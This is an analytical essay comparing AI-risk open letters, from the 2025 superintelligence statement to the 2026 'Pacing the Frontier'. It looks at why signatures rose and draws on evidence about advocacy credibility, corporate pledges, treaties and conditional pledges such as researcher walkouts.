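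Ball added that he would have kept quiet if the signers had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the safety condition because he didn't see how existing research could continue while developers waited to meet it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the statement and had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball would have objected anyway. Ball's remark still makes some sense, because "never" can express a moral view, while "not until it is safe" implies that somebody will decide what is safe and forbid everything else in the meantime.

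Boaz Barak of OpenAI also thought the text was the wrong basis for a law. He called it "vague" and "hard to operationalize", since nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how developing it differs from developing AI in general. He thought transparency was essential to safety and feared that a prohibition would drive companies or countries to build AI in secret. A commenter replied that the signers hadn't mentioned laws. Restrictions can be voluntary, as when biologists agreed among themselves in 1975 to pause some genetic engineering research, or when engineers adopted standards against email abuse. But most readers will take "prohibition" to mean a law, and competing AI companies have far more money at stake than those biologists had.

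Even Stuart Russell, a prominent signer, played down the idea of a ban. Hardin quotes him in the launch release as saying that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Russell had in mind something like the rules for other dangerous technologies, whereas Ball read the same statement as a call for a world authority.

Critics faulted the statement both for demanding too much and for specifying too little, and these complaints reinforce each other. When a statement makes a drastic demand without saying who would enforce it, opponents can assume the version they fear most, whereas the same omission in a mild statement lets potential supporters imagine the version they like best.

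Alexander and Tegmark are right that agreement on a goal can come before agreement on a mechanism. But a government that wanted to act on the statement would learn little from it about which mechanism the signers would accept. Some signers would presumably withdraw their support once the government proposed a mechanism, as Ball predicted.

### What did "Pacing the Frontier" gain by asking for less?

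In July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier" called for preparation instead of a prohibition. The table compares the institute's count of staff who signed the 2025 statement with akrolsmir's launch-day count for "Pacing the Frontier".

| Company | Superintelligence statement | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 |
| Google (2025 count: DeepMind only) | 5 | 191 |
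| Meta | 0 | 62 |
| Total | 15 | 1,116 |

Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was among the new signers. He wrote that he didn't know whether or when it would be necessary to slow AI down, but that having no plan for doing so would be "negligent". This is consistent with his 2025 objection that nobody had an acceptable way to enforce a prohibition, because the new text called for government help in developing the means of slowing down.

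Barak also signed. His case is a better comparison than Ball's because he worked at OpenAI both times, whereas Ball had since joined a company that endorsed the new text. Barak had criticised the 2025 statement as vague, but "pacing" is hardly more precise than "superintelligence". The vagueness probably bothered him in 2025 because the statement called for a prohibition he might then have to obey, which is much more threatening than an unclear request to develop tools.

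Mowshowitz judged that the text was on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that its organisers couldn't have said more, or said it more explicitly, without losing important signers. He credited their decisions to ask for groundwork but not yet for intervention, to write "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop", and not to spell out the full danger. People could therefore sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down.

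Soares thought these choices gave up too much. He called the text "decent by the standards of 2024" and went through it clause by clause. It opens with the claim that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a large chance of collapsing, but begin their joint statement by praising the commutes it could make possible. He objected to "To realize AI's potential" because AI also has the potential to wipe people out. He thought the references to security measures and oversight would lead readers to believe ordinary precautions could contain a superintelligence.

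He did praise the signers for being frank about automated AI research and for clearly asking for help. But he wanted them to say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed that this wording was better, and that the word "may" should have made it easy enough to sign. He still supported the organisers' decision because he believed the word "stop" would have driven many people away.

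Nobody tested that belief by circulating both versions. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 extinction statement, which is some evidence against the broader idea that frank language about the danger loses signers. But they weren't asking for any particular action. A lab head may be willing to name the danger or to request a policy, but not to do both in one text, because the danger then becomes an argument for going further than the policy.

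The organisers also gave up any description of the tools they wanted. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, read the text as implying that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good response. They called "pacing" vague and said a specific version would need to identify which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, set thresholds for them, and reward companies for moving people and computing power into safety work and useful applications.

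They suggest that concrete thresholds could win over some sceptics, because someone who thinks AI will never reach a threshold loses little by agreeing to slow down if it does. This is a good argument that more detail need not always reduce the number of signatures, but the 2025 debate is a discouraging precedent. Mowshowitz noted that the loudest opponents of that statement objected even though they didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years, which meant a reasonable version would hardly have affected AI development in the meantime.

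More detail can also divide supporters. Fist and Khan list seven goals, including extending the US lead in AI so that the government has more time to manage the risks. A reader who liked the article objected that this would mean speeding up the work that pacing is supposed to restrain. "Pacing the Frontier" avoided that argument by leaving the question open.

Mowshowitz thought the number of signatures showed "unmistakably" that many lab employees were terrified of what might happen next. The text doesn't support a conclusion that strong. It mentions "a real risk" of losing control, and some of the signers who commented publicly weren't alarmed by the current pace. The organisers made it possible for frightened and unfrightened people to sign together, which makes the list weaker evidence of fear.

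### How much of the difference came from the wording?

The number of signers at the four companies rose about 74-fold between the two statements. The request changed, but so did nearly everything else that could affect whether an employee signs.

The Future of Life Institute sought the general public's support for its superintelligence statement, while "Pacing the Frontier" focused on lab employees and let them withhold their names. The superintelligence statement, which demands a prohibition, has more than fifty times as many signatures, but this difference in recruitment alone makes the totals useless for judging how the wording affected people's willingness to sign.

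Lab leaders had also changed their positions. Axios reported that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to openly ask for a way to pause AI development worldwide, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published twelve days before the statement, found that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each set out their views within five weeks and reached remarkably similar conclusions. An employee who signed in July was agreeing with the head of their lab, whereas one who signed in October 2025 was asking for something that no US lab head would endorse.

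AI had also become more capable. Fist and Khan cite an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, the length would have grown about 2.4-fold in the nine months between the statements. OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face breach a week before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. Mowshowitz wrote that the breach should change people's views about whether to intervene, so it probably made some employees more willing to sign a statement of any kind.

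An example with invented numbers shows how much these changes could explain. Suppose the 2026 organisers reached ten times as many lab employees, and the breach and faster progress made each of them three times as likely to sign any given text. Together these changes would increase signatures 30-fold, leaving a factor of only 2.5 for the wording and the bosses' approval to explain.

Growing alarm can't easily explain why the lab heads signed in 2023 but not in 2025, because AI became much more powerful in between. That makes the earlier change better evidence that the demand mattered. But much else could have changed in two and a half years, and their companies had far more to lose by 2025. Mowshowitz thought many people had become much worse on AI risk since 2023 and wondered whether they would still sign the extinction statement.

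The most useful comparison is between the pause letter and the extinction statement, which came out 69 days apart in spring 2023. The technology barely changed in that time, yet Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all declined to sign the letter and then signed the statement. The two had different organisers, and the row over the letter may have made lab heads keener to show that they took the danger seriously. But Hassabis objected to the pause itself, and Altman complained about how the letter defined it, so the demand for a pause was probably the main reason they refused. All three ran companies that the pause would have held back, while Bengio, who signed both, did not run one.

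## Are specific promises and demands believed and kept in other fields?

The pause letter and the extinction statement had different organisers and described the danger differently, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a specific demand. An experiment could isolate it by giving similar readers texts that differ only in what they ask for, but there doesn't seem to be one on AI risk statements. The closest study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which surveyed the Harvard audience again after a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that it should be a global priority. But everyone surveyed had attended the same event, so the results can't show whether a more specific message would have persuaded them more.

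Researchers in other fields have run experiments on how audiences judge advocacy, mostly advocacy by climate scientists. Others have tracked what companies, investors and governments did after signing a promise. Whether an audience believes a promise and whether the signer keeps it are separate questions, because audiences can misjudge which promises will be kept.

### Does naming a policy cost a scientist credibility?

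In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. The versions ranged from news of recent evidence to calls for particular policies. The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* reports a sample of 1,235.

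In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, one of the researchers writes that participants found Wilson equally credible whether he described new evidence, discussed a range of policies or called for action without naming a policy. Asking for lower carbon emissions from coal-fired power plants didn't lower his credibility either. He lost credibility only when he argued for building more nuclear plants, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reported that the drop was slight.

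The coal and nuclear demands were both specific, so specificity can't explain why only one of them reduced Wilson's credibility. The researchers thought this was because of the subject of nuclear power, not because he had taken sides. But the coal demand didn't make him more credible than the general call for action did, so the experiment also doesn't support the idea that audiences find scientists more credible when they name a policy.

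In *Controversy matters*, a follow-up by most of the same team, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested the role of controversy by giving 2,453 American adults a newspaper article by Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. A third of the versions only described the danger, a third also called for a law that few people would mind, and a third also called for a law that divides opinion. For flu, the mild law would put up signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings, and the divisive one would require every American to get an annual flu shot. Both laws are specific, so specificity can't explain a difference in how readers responded to them.

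Participants then rated Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale. After finding errors in their data, the researchers published new figures in *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019). The table shows how many points each call for a law added or subtracted, compared with an article that only described the danger. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

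| Topic | Law that few people would mind | Law that divides opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.30* | −0.01 |

Only the demand for compulsory flu shots clearly hurt Wilson's credibility, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Three of the other specific demands made him more credible than making none. Each version had only about 200 participants, and the answer buttons were slightly mislabelled, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

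The participants' views of Wilson's motives help explain the results. Those who read his call for compulsory flu shots were more likely to think his politics had motivated him, and less likely to think he wanted to inform or serve the public. Wanting to persuade people didn't count against him, and on flu and climate change, participants who thought he was trying to persuade them found him slightly more credible once the researchers had allowed for the other motives.

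An AI researcher who signs a call for a ban might therefore lose credibility with people who dislike bans, but not just because the call is specific. The size of the loss would depend on the audience. Most Americans polled by the Future of Life Institute wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agree it is safe, so the public might see a ban the way Wilson's readers saw hand-washing signs. A White House official who thinks a ban would give China the lead might see it the way those readers saw compulsory vaccination.

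These experiments test how people respond to one scientist speaking in his own words, not to hundreds signing a shared text. They also measure what people think of the speaker. A reader can think a scientist is honest and competent but still learn nothing about the danger from the scientist's signature, for example because nearly every scientist would have signed.

### Have later studies agreed?

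A Dutch experiment gave a slightly more favourable result. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) asked people to read about the benefits of replacing garden tiles with plants. One version of the text only explained the science, while in the other the scientist also told readers to get rid of their tiles. The researchers had predicted no difference, but the 996 people in the analysis found the scientist slightly more credible when he gave advice, with average scores for the versions all between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. The advice didn't clearly make readers feel more called to change their gardens.

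The advice also seems to have divided readers somewhat. Those already worried about climate change tended to rate the scientist higher for giving it, and those who weren't tended to rate him lower. If the same happens with AI, a specific demand would strengthen signers' credibility with people who already agree but weaken it with the people they most need to persuade. The effect was small, though, and the advice was about garden tiles, which few people feel strongly about.

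Some studies are less reassuring. *Preregistration*, the published plan for a large trial of ways to strengthen trust in climate scientists, cites an experiment by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020) in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change what they were doing. Van Sebille and colleagues describe mixed results from a survey by Cologna and colleagues (2021), in which 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific policies. Advocacy made a scientist seem less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy.

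*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*, a 2026 review by Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, covers the whole field, including work on open letters. It found no consistent evidence that advocacy helps or harms scientists' credibility, public trust or support for climate action, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*. This evidence gives AI researchers little reason to refuse to sign a specific demand for fear of losing the public's trust, or to expect to gain much trust by signing.

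### Do people believe advocates who follow their own advice?

In the version of the Dutch experiment that included advice, the scientist also mentioned that he had recently removed all the tiles from his own garden. Readers may have trusted him slightly more because he had acted on his beliefs, not because he told them what to do.

A study of solar panels is much better evidence that this matters. Between 2012 and 2015, a campaign in Connecticut appointed a volunteer in each participating town to persuade neighbours to install panels through a group-buying scheme. Some volunteers installed panels through the scheme themselves, but most didn't. *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues, 2018) compared 58 towns that had 1.4 million residents in total. Volunteers who had installed panels through the scheme recruited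 62.8% more households than those who hadn't.

Keener volunteers might have been more likely both to buy panels and to recruit well. Some volunteers had roofs that were too shaded or badly shaped for panels, regardless of how keen they were. In a near-final draft, the same team (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues) used only the differences in installation that came from the volunteers' roofs, and still found that installing panels helped with recruitment. A shaded roof might also mean a leafy town where few neighbours could install panels, but the main result held when the researchers allowed for the number of suitable homes.

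They then ran three online experiments with 1,805 participants. In the first, 200 people read an appeal from a volunteer and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to install solar panels. The average was 5.06 if the volunteer had installed them and 3.97 if not, a difference of three-quarters of a standard deviation. In the third, the researchers replaced solar panels with four less common habits, such as buying only second-hand goods. The advocate's own behaviour still mattered, but the effect was less than half as large.

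The second experiment tested why behaviour matters. Each of 399 participants read that they had overheard the volunteer talking in confidence about whether solar panels were worthwhile.

| | Overheard praising panels | Overheard doubting panels |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who didn't install them | 4.89 | not given separately |
| Volunteer who installed them | not given separately | 2.46 |
| Average for both | 5.20 | 2.40 |

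Participants were far more willing to follow a believer who hadn't installed panels than a doubter who had. Once they knew what the volunteer privately thought, whether the volunteer had installed panels made little difference (the averages were 4.00 for those who had and 3.60 for those who hadn't). Participants had evidently been treating the volunteer's behaviour as a sign of belief, as signaling theory predicts, rather than simply disliking hypocrites.

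This is a good reason to expect audiences to discount a lab head who signs a warning and keeps building AI. It also suggests that reliable evidence of what lab heads say in private, such as internal emails, could add more to their credibility than another signature, if they are as worried in private as in public.

However, a homeowner who believes in solar panels can gain by installing them even if nobody else does, so not installing them is a fairly clear sign of doubt. Continuing to build AI is weaker evidence that a lab head doubts the danger, because a lab head who believes in it may still gain nothing by stopping alone. An audience may not take this difference into account.

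An academic who signs a call for regulation can't follow their own advice, because only a government can regulate. An audience may still look at the signer's own behaviour. Van Sebille and colleagues cite experiments by Attari and colleagues in which readers found climate scientists with large carbon footprints much less credible and were less willing to support the policies those scientists recommended. For an AI researcher, the comparable behaviour might be taking or turning down a job at a frontier lab.

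Visible action doesn't always persuade people, though. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron showed 2,856 Americans accounts of an environmental scientist who endorsed a protest or took part in one. Contrary to their prediction, neither act reduced public support for oil and gas. Joining a protest shows commitment, but most Americans probably already believe that environmental scientists dislike fossil fuels, so they learn little from it.

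### Can vague wording replace a lie?

In the experiments on climate scientists, researchers decided how specific each message would be. When speakers choose their own wording, the choice itself can be informative. *Hiding an inconvenient truth* (Serra Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2011) studied this in a laboratory game where a leader and a follower could each contribute to a shared project. Only the leader knew whether the project's value was low, medium or high. Before deciding whether to contribute, the follower saw whether the leader had done so.

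An example with invented payoffs shows why the leader might want to hide the truth. Suppose a contribution costs the contributor 1 and gives each player 0.3 if the value is low, 0.7 if it is medium and 1.5 if it is high. If the value is high, each player gains by contributing, whatever the other player does. If it is medium, a player gets back only 0.7 from their own contribution, but if both contribute, each receives 1.4 and gains 0.4 overall.

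If the players can't talk, a follower who sees the leader contribute knows only that the value is medium or high. If these are equally likely, contributing returns 1.1 on average, so the follower contributes. But a follower who learned that the value was medium would keep the money. The leader would foresee this and not contribute either, so both would end up with nothing. A medium value is therefore an inconvenient truth, because both players are better off if the follower doesn't know it.

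In the experiment, leaders who had to state an exact value often lied when it was medium. When the rules allowed vague messages, leaders tended to use them at the medium value but not at the high one. A careful follower could have worked out that a vague message meant a medium value, because a leader who saw a high value had no reason to be vague. But followers ignored the messages and kept contributing.

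Like the leader in this game, an executive at a frontier lab has private knowledge of how dangerous the lab's models are and a reason to withhold some of it. If the executive is vague when they could have been precise, the audience should wonder why. But real audiences may be as slow to wonder as the followers in the game, and if so, a lab would lose little credibility by being vague.

Signing a text is different because most signers didn't write it. The organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" also had an innocent reason to be vague, which was to attract more signers. Its vague wording is therefore poor evidence that an ordinary signer is hiding anything, though it is better evidence about those who helped draft it, such as OpenAI.

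### Do companies keep the broad promises they sign?

The UN Global Compact is a set of ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. To join, a company needs only a letter of support from its chief executive. It must then report on its progress, but the Compact doesn't verify the reports. Early on, a company could go four years without filing a report before the Compact removed it.

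*"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) followed 2,950 US companies from 2000 to 2010, 42 of which had joined the UN Global Compact by the end of 2009. It used ratings that list each company's strengths and concerns separately. Strengths are mostly things a company can add cheaply, such as a recycling programme or a written human rights policy. Concerns are problems that cost a lot to fix, such as hazardous waste or labour abuses in the supply chain. Earlier research had found that the environmental concerns track a company's actual pollution, while the strengths don't.

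Berliner and Prakash compared how members' ratings changed after joining with how ratings changed at companies that never joined. Members gained about 1.1 more strengths than non-members, but also about 0.5 more concerns. The same pattern appeared when they compared members only with companies of similar size, profits and industry. Members had apparently taken cheap steps that looked good and left alone the problems that were expensive to fix.

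Berliner and Prakash's study is better evidence that joining didn't make these companies fix expensive problems than that it made them worse. Only 42 companies joined, and some may have done so because they expected trouble. Campaigners may also look harder for faults in companies that claim to be responsible. Berliner and Prakash found no sign that members' concerns received extra scrutiny, but they had to use a cruder comparison to test for it.

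Companies that later joined the Compact already had more concerns than other companies. Joining costs almost nothing, and a company with a bad reputation has more to gain from it, so worse companies can be more likely to join, the reverse of the sorting in Spence's model. Anyone who took membership as evidence of a clean record would have been wrong on average.

The Compact's principles are vague and its members face almost no checks, so the study can't show which of these mattered more. Berliner and Prakash describe a more informative case, the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. At first, its members did little more to protect the environment than they would have done anyway. In 2005 the programme introduced outside monitoring, and a later study found that members then polluted less than non-members. That suggests checking matters a great deal, although other things may have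 changed too. Strict checks can also put companies off, and Berliner and Prakash warn that few may join a programme that demands too much.

Investors' promises have a similarly mixed record. Fund managers who sign the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment agree to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they invest. Soohun Kim and Aaron Yoon (2023) found in *Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG* that US funds attracted more money after signing but didn't on average improve the ESG scores of their holdings. Rajna Gibson Brandon and colleagues (2022) studied investors around the world in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* and found that signatories outside the United States held companies with better ESG scores than non-signatories did. In the United States, signatories' holdings had no better ESG scores than those of non-signatories,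 and some groups of signatories had worse scores.

All these investors had signed the same principles, so the wording can't explain why the Americans behaved differently. Clients, regulators and rivals presumably gave investors in each country different reasons to keep their word. The same could be true of AI companies in different countries that sign the same international text.

In August 2019, the heads of 181 large US companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a business lobby group, committing them to serve customers, workers and communities as well as shareholders. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that the signatories had broken environmental and labour rules more often than other companies in their industries. This may partly reflect their size, since signatories tended to have larger market shares and a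 company with more factories has more chances to break a rule, but their records didn't show that they were unusually responsible.

These studies are a reasonable guide to company endorsements, which can improve a company's reputation just when the company needs it, as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face breach. They apply much less well to individual signers, because a professor who asks a government to license AI models hasn't promised to do anything, has no customers to win over and usually has no bad record to distract from.

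### Do treaties change behaviour or attract the already willing?

Governments keep most of the promises they make in treaties, even though most violations go unpunished. In the 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most violations come from ambiguous wording or a lack of money and expertise, not bad faith. On that view, clearer treaties and practical help would do more good than penalties, and specific promises should be easier to keep.

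In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argued that states keep most treaties because most ask for little more than states would have done anyway. They call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. A deeper treaty gives states more reason to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement.

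Suppose a country would cut its pollution by 10% without any treaty. If it signs a treaty that requires a cut of 8%, it will comply fully and the treaty will have achieved nothing. If it signs one that requires 30% and manages only 20%, it will have broken its promise, but its cut will be twice as large as it would have been without a treaty. A high rate of compliance can therefore mean that a treaty required little.

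The same is true of AI risk statements. Hardly anyone can break the extinction statement, so keeping to it shows almost nothing about a signer. If several labs had signed the pause letter and one had paused for three months instead of six, critics could have accused it of breaking its word, even though it would have done more than any lab that signed only the extinction statement. This argument applies to signers who control what a lab does. For others, the closest equivalent to depth is how much they would lose if the government did what they asked.

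A second dispute is about whether signing a demanding promise has any effect on the states that keep it. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday international transactions. The promise is specific, and the Fund monitors whether governments keep it. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments than those that hadn't, and concluded that the commitment constrained them.

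Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that these governments already differed from non-signers before they signed. The Fund discouraged governments from accepting Article VIII until they were ready to comply, and many had already removed their restrictions. When she allowed for hidden differences between governments, such as political will, most of the apparent effect of signing disappeared.

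Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They agreed that selection was a serious problem but thought von Stein's statistical model relied on doubtful assumptions. They instead matched signatories with similar governments that hadn't signed, and still found that signing made a difference. But matching can account only for differences researchers can measure, and political will is hard to measure. The disagreement is about which method's assumptions are less implausible, and the data can't fully settle that.

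Who is right may not matter much to somebody who wants to learn from a signature. Suppose 50 governments sign and 45 of them keep payments open, while only 20 of the 50 that don't sign do so. If 40 of the signers would have kept payments open anyway, signing changed the behaviour of only five governments. But a government that keeps payments open is still almost five times as likely to have signed as one that doesn't (45/65 against 5/35), so a signature is good evidence of what a government will do. This can be true even if a treaty only screens its members and doesn't change how they behave.

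This part of the debate applies to individuals better than the rest does. An AI researcher's signature can likewise be informative without changing what the researcher does. But the Fund's staff knew a good deal about each government's policies and could discourage governments that weren't ready, while the organisers of AI risk statements generally check signers' identities but not their views.

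## Can a statement be designed so that signatures mean more?

Organisers decide how people sign, though they can't see what signers believe. They can publish names one at a time or all at once, ask signers one question or several, and choose how much to tell the audience about who received the text. They could change most of these rules without rewording the demand.

### What if people could sign only if others did?

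Tegmark told lab employees who were nervous about signing the superintelligence statement that they could email him, "I'll sign this if N others from my company do", setting N at 5, 10 or whatever made them comfortable. This is a conditional pledge, which takes effect only if a stated number of others make it too.

There doesn't seem to be a public record of how many people accepted the offer, but it can't have had much effect. The Future of Life Institute later counted no more than six signers at any US frontier lab, so an employee willing to sign only if ten colleagues did would not have had that condition met at any of them.

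Suppose a company has 100 employees, of whom 10 will sign a statement regardless of who else does. Another 20 will sign if at least 10 others do, 30 will sign if at least 50 others do, and 40 will never sign. If names appear online as people sign, the first 10 sign, the next 20 see their names and join, and the list stops at 30. The other 30 willing people don't sign because the list never reaches 50, although all 60 would have their conditions met if they signed together.

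Now suppose each employee tells a trusted organiser in confidence how many others must sign before they will. The organiser finds the largest group in which everyone's condition is met. It has 60 members, so each would sign alongside 59 others, and the organiser publishes all 60 names together without anyone having changed their mind about AI.

If those 60 agree with the statement and the other 40 don't, the two lists compare as follows.

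| | Open signing | Conditional pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Names published | 30 | 60 |
| Signers who would have signed alone | 33% | 17% |
| Non-signers who agree with the statement | 43% | 0% |

The longer list is a better guide to how many employees agree, but a worse guide to how much any of them would risk.

The result is also fragile. If nine of the most cautious employees are on holiday, each of the remaining 51 willing people still has 50 co-signers, and all 51 names are published. If a tenth is away, the remaining cautious employees would have only 49 co-signers each, and the list falls back to 30. An outsider comparing the two lists might think that support had collapsed, even though only one more person was absent.

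A single threshold for everybody is simpler but riskier. In this company, any threshold from 51 to 60 would work. If the organiser chose 61, no names would be published, not even those of the 10 people who would have signed an ordinary open letter.

What the signatures show also depends on why the cautious employees want 50 others to sign. If they fear their manager, the pledge reveals a view they already held. If they think 50 colleagues are unlikely to be wrong, they are partly relying on the others' judgement, and the 60 names provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

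Secrecy creates a further problem if organisers announce only their successes. Ten groups might collect pledges in confidence, and the public would hear only about the one that reached its threshold. Organisers can avoid this by announcing the threshold and a deadline before they collect any names.

### Could researchers pledge to stop work?

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a conditional pledge that would require much more of its signers. The first step would be to survey employees of frontier labs on whether they would accept any version of the pledge and, if not, what was stopping them. In the basic version, once at least N employees of every frontier lab had signed, all the signers would stop advancing AI capabilities for at least K months. They could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or turn up and refuse to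 work on anything except safety.

If some version was popular enough, a secure website would collect real names and check where each person worked. The public would see only a tally for each lab, such as 27 people at one and 98 at another, with the labs' identities disguised. The site would publish the names only if every lab's tally reached N.

The proposer was partly inspired by biologists who agreed to halt research towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. The proposer couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it on. Nobody appears to have launched the survey or the website.

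The trigger would be hard to reach because each lab's employees could block it. The proposer's first list had seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, all seven would do so only 21% of the time. Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" didn't have to give up anything, but only 62 of them were from Meta at launch. Le360's list of the signers' employers includes xAI but neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek.

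Lowering N would make the trigger easier to reach but the walkout weaker. A hundred people are less than 2% of Anthropic's staff, by the LinkedIn figures, and about 1% of OpenAI's. Their leaving would noticeably slow a lab only if they included researchers it would struggle to replace. One commenter doubted that researchers matter as much as computing power. The commenter also estimated that less trustworthy labs were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to join. The proposer replied that labs still need their researchers, but accepted that time may be running out for a walkout to have a major effect.

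The organisers would also have to confirm a pledger's employment at a lab without alerting the lab, and the proposer knew of no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. The survey would probably need approval from an ethics board, and therefore a university or research institute as a partner.

Pledgers could lose their jobs, and for some the consequences would go beyond lost pay. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated elsewhere. Many are now citizens or permanent residents, but a dismissed worker on an H-1B visa would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. A three-month walkout could outlast their right to stay in the country. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. If the people most at risk can't safely make the pledge, it will undercount them, as an ordinary statement does.

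### Does safety in numbers make a pledge less convincing?

A lab can easily dismiss five engineers but would struggle to replace five hundred. The five-hundredth person to walk out takes much less risk than someone who leaves alone, and so shows less resolve. A promise to stop work for three months without pay still shows some resolve, because each person loses the same pay however many colleagues join.

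How much a pledge commits a signer to depends on the kind of work they do and the kind of leave they promise to take. A safety researcher who promises to do only safety research commits to nothing new, while an engineer who trains models commits to a lot by promising to take unpaid leave. The website would do better to count these pledges separately, because a combined total would be hard to interpret.

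The cost also arises only if the trigger occurs. Suppose a walkout would cost a researcher $150,000 in pay, and the researcher values its effects at $50,000, for a net loss of $100,000. If the trigger has a 50% chance of occurring, the expected loss from pledging is $50,000. If the chance is only 1%, the expected loss is $1,000. Someone who values adding a name to the public count at more than $1,000 would then pledge, while hoping never to walk out.

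The proposer would also let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, particularly if they left the lab. Unless the organisers limited that right, a half-hearted researcher could pledge early and withdraw as the tally approached N. The organisers could, for example, allow only people changing jobs to withdraw once the tally reached 80% of N. The proposer expected the tally to be a stronger statement than an open letter even if nobody ever walked out. This is plausible when the tally is close to N and withdrawing is difficult, but much less so when the tally is far from N.

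After the trigger, the published names would put pressure on signers to follow through, because colleagues would know who had promised to leave and hadn't. Even so, a walkout is less certain than a conditional signature, because an organiser can publish 60 signatures without further help from the signers but can't make 60 people walk out.

A pledge that never reached its trigger would be hard to interpret. The proposer thought such a failure would strengthen the case for government action by showing that researchers were reluctant to act and that the industry couldn't regulate itself. It could equally mean that most researchers weren't worried, didn't trust the website or had never heard of it. The preliminary survey would help, because it would record people's reasons before anyone saw the result.

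Six months later, Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, suggested a strike of two weeks to a month to demand progress towards a pause. Technical researchers in government and at nonprofits would join lab employees, and they would all spend the time on policy work and lobbying. Abu Baker argued that each person would face less risk because the strike would be collective and in good faith, and because chief executives already accept the need to slow down. The first reason is by far the strongest. An executive who wants every lab to slow down together may still dismiss staff who stop work at one of them.

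Participants would give up far less in a two-week strike than in a walkout lasting months, so it could attract more people, but joining would be weaker evidence of each person's commitment. Abu Baker suggested the two-week strike tentatively, as an idea for others to criticise.

### Have other conditional pledges attracted enough people?

One conditional pledge is already open to the public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) invites people to promise to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence if 100,000 people make the same promise. At the end of May 2026, the pledge page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, showed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target. Another 1,896 people had asked for updates. MIRI was still inviting pledges in August.

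The organisers chose a high threshold because they think a small march can send the wrong message. When the count stood at 711, the page's designer hoped to pass 1,000, when newcomers might start to think the march could happen. The designer explained in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* that nobody was yet pushing the march hard, since "conditional kickstarters are cheap". The low total is therefore weak evidence about how many people would march if MIRI campaigned for it.

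A commenter wanted to start with 10,000 people, pointing to Moscow in 2011, where one large rally against electoral fraud led to a bigger one. The pledge's designer expected a march of 10,000 to take about as much work as one of 100,000, and didn't want to ask famous people for favours twice. Another commenter would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000. A higher threshold can therefore attract more pledges, but it also makes it less likely that anyone will have to keep them.

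It is also unclear how firmly these people have committed. They don't know when the march would be, and one commenter said that even with 30 days' notice, fewer than half of possible dates would be feasible. The designer thought most ordinary pledgers would mean something like a good-faith effort to attend. There is also no deadline, so the total could include people who pledged years earlier and have since lost interest, and the public may never learn that the attempt has failed.

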